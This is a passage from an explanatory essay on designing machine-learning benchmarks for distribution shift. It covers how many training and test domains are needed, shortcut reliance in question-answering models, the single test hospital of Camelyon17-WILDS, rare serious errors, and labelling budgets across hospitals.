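where E is the number of training domains, m is the number of distinct inputs, and c is a constant. The number h, between 0 and 1, is low if the domains barely agree on the right answers. The bound holds even with unlimited data from every training domain. When h is low enough for the square root to apply, reducing the excess error from 10 points to 1 can require 100 times as many domains. This is what it means for the number of domains to grow polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

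Suppose 55% of hospitals label a certain kind of patch as tumour and 45% don't, and a model has to learn the majority's rule. A million slides from one hospital show only that hospital's rule. A researcher would have to survey about 400 hospitals to estimate the 55% with a margin of error of five percentage points.

The theorem shows that no method can guarantee success with only a few training domains when nothing else is known about how domains differ. Its proof uses domains whose labels vary at random around an underlying answer. A dataset with the same labelling rule throughout doesn't have this variation, so the theorem does not show that every benchmark needs hundreds of training domains.

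Wang and colleagues also tested ERM on ColoredMNIST, with a test domain in which colour was unrelated to the label. Accuracy rose from 67.0% with four training domains to 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192. The best possible score without using colour is 75%, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong.

This supports the value of more domains, but the design made them unusually helpful. Red went with one label in some training domains and with the opposite label in others. The researchers picked the strength and direction of this correlation uniformly at random, so the correlations increasingly cancelled out as they added domains, and the pooled training data became more like the test data. Real hospitals may all have the same bias, in which case adding more of them would not cancel it.

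The number of test domains a benchmark needs depends on how much accuracy varies between domains and how precise the accuracy estimate has to be. The theorem does not determine this number because it is about training domains.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with empirical risk minimisation on four of six domains at a time and tested them on the other two. Accuracy ranged from 71.0% on photos with water to 82.3% on photos with grass, so a benchmark with a single test domain could have produced either figure. Models trained on data from the test domains scored 86.2% on water and 90.3% on grass, so the difference in difficulty between the two domains explains only about 4 points of the 11-point gap.

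### Test sets that share a shortcut

Even testing a model on several new sources may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined models trained on SQuAD, the question-answering test based on Wikipedia. Some were among the most downloaded of their kind, and the researchers trained others.

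One study ranked models by their scores on each of five datasets other than SQuAD that earlier studies had used as out-of-distribution tests, and then by how much they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. It measured this reliance by dividing SQuAD's test questions into those that a shortcut can solve and those that it can't, and calculating how much a model's accuracy fell from the first group to the second.

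The table shows how well the rankings by score agreed with the average ranking by shortcuts, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relationship:

| Test dataset | Agreement |
|---|---|
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (the ordinary test) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

TriviaQA had the highest agreement, above 0.8. A researcher who used Natural Questions to find the most robust model would have learned almost nothing about these shortcuts, and would have done better with the ordinary test.

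One possible explanation is that the new datasets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD. Models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on these datasets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts. Accuracy fell by about 3% for a model trained on SQuAD or Natural Questions, but by about 15% for TriviaQA and 16% for SearchQA. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, though, because TriviaQA was also the best dataset for exposing them. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and Natural Questions affects the scores more than the shortcuts do.

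The comparison covers only five shortcuts, and the ordinary test may look better than it should because the shortcut measure uses the same questions. A stronger model may also do well on most datasets and rely less on shortcuts, so the agreement doesn't prove that a dataset detects shortcuts directly. Still, the results are a good reason to check whether a shortcut works on the test data instead of assuming that a different source will break it. If the shortcut is known, this is easy to check as Štefánik and colleagues did, by reporting separate scores for the items it solves and the items it doesn't.

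### One test hospital

Camelyon17-WILDS, the five-hospital dataset in WILDS, meets many of the nine criteria. Every patch is labelled with its hospital and slide. The test hospital is absent from training, and detectors do face new hospitals in practice. The problem also seems solvable. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

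The main weakness is that the out-of-distribution test has only one distribution, although the dataset has several. The test therefore has the same problem as an ordinary benchmark, except that its single distribution is Q instead of P.

Ordinary training scored 84.9% on the validation hospital and 70.3% on the test hospital. Even if the two hospitals had been chosen at random, the prediction interval for a third hospital's score would be about ±160 points around their average, which is useless for a score between 0 and 100. But Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so 70.3% is probably too low for a typical new hospital. The validation score is probably a little too high, because they used that hospital to decide when to stop training.

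The results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the test hospital and 3.1 at the validation hospital. WILDS therefore specifies ten runs on this dataset, compared with three on most of the others. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from this source to about 2 points at the test hospital, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other hospitals.

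The dataset has no hospitals in reserve, so the only protection against repeated use is an instruction to leave the test set until the final evaluation. Koh and colleagues therefore warn developers about overfitting to the test hospital. The hospitals differ most visibly in stain, and specialised methods that vary the colours of training images had already closed the gap on a dataset made from the same slides. A detector trained with such a method could pass the test and still fail at a hospital with older patients or a different mix of cancers. WILDS has a separate leaderboard that doesn't allow colour-specific techniques, which helps compare general training methods but adds no other kind of shift to the test.

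Testing on each hospital in turn would help, but adding slides from more hospitals would be better. Without them, the benchmark is good evidence of whether a detector can cope with one unusual hospital but weak evidence of how it would do at hospitals in general.

### Rare and serious errors

A dataset could meet all nine criteria and still miss the errors that matter most. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) object in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that tests based on distributions, including shifted ones, count errors without considering how serious they are. For a driving system, missing a pedestrian is far worse than missing a can in the street. They want developers to test as software engineers do, by writing down the required behaviour and checking it case by case, including unusual cases.

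Suppose two systems each classify 10,000 objects in street scenes. System A makes 200 mistakes, all about cans. System B makes 100 mistakes, ten of them about pedestrians. A is the better choice, even though it is 98% accurate and B is 99% accurate, because misclassifying a pedestrian is more dangerous than misclassifying a can. Testing both systems in more cities wouldn't reveal this difference if the benchmark still reported only accuracy.

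Sampling is also a slow way to find rare failures. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so it would take about three million successful tests to show that the system fails less than once in a million. If the danger is a pedestrian standing in front of a stop sign, collecting photos of that scene is much quicker.

This is a strong objection to relying on average scores, but a specification can't replace data from several distributions. Someone has to think of a case before writing a test for it, and few people would have guessed that newspapers dropping the dots from "U.S." would affect a model that writes headlines. Samples from new sources can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. Passing the written tests also doesn't show how often the system will fail in use.

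A benchmark can combine the two by treating each specified situation as a test domain with its own minimum score. The builders might require a cancer detector to find 99% of large tumours at every test hospital, but allow more mistakes on tiny clusters. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recognise the importance of testing under distribution shift. They also recommend testing a model together with the other components of its eventual system, which a dataset of inputs and answers cannot do by itself.

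### The cost

Collecting this data takes a lot of work. To build NICO++, Zhang and colleagues searched for more than 32,000 combinations of objects and contexts and downloaded over a million images. They kept an image only if two annotators agreed on both its object and its domain, which left about 232,000. Medical data is even harder to collect, because privacy laws often prevent hospitals from sharing records, and each new hospital requires new agreements before anyone can label its slides.

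But a benchmark with more domains can need fewer labels. Suppose a new hospital costs as much to add as labelling 400 patches, and the total budget is equivalent to 10,000 labels. Accuracy is about 80%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between hospitals. The number of patches per hospital that gives the most precise estimate of average accuracy is

√( a(1 − a)/t² × cost of a hospital/cost of a label ) = √( 0.16/0.0064 × 400 ) = 100

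where a is the accuracy and t is the standard deviation between hospitals. Each hospital then costs the equivalent of 500 labels, so the budget covers 20 hospitals and 2,000 patches, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Spending the same money on a single hospital would buy 9,600 patches and a standard error of 8.0 points. This assumes that the patches are independent, so they should come from as many different patients as possible.

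The advantage is smaller if the hospitals are very similar. With a standard deviation of 1 point between them, the best plan would be about eight hospitals with 800 patches each. The standard error would then be 0.6 points, compared with 1.1 for a single hospital. A builder who doesn't know how much hospitals differ can first label a few hundred patches at each of several hospitals, then decide whether to pay for more.
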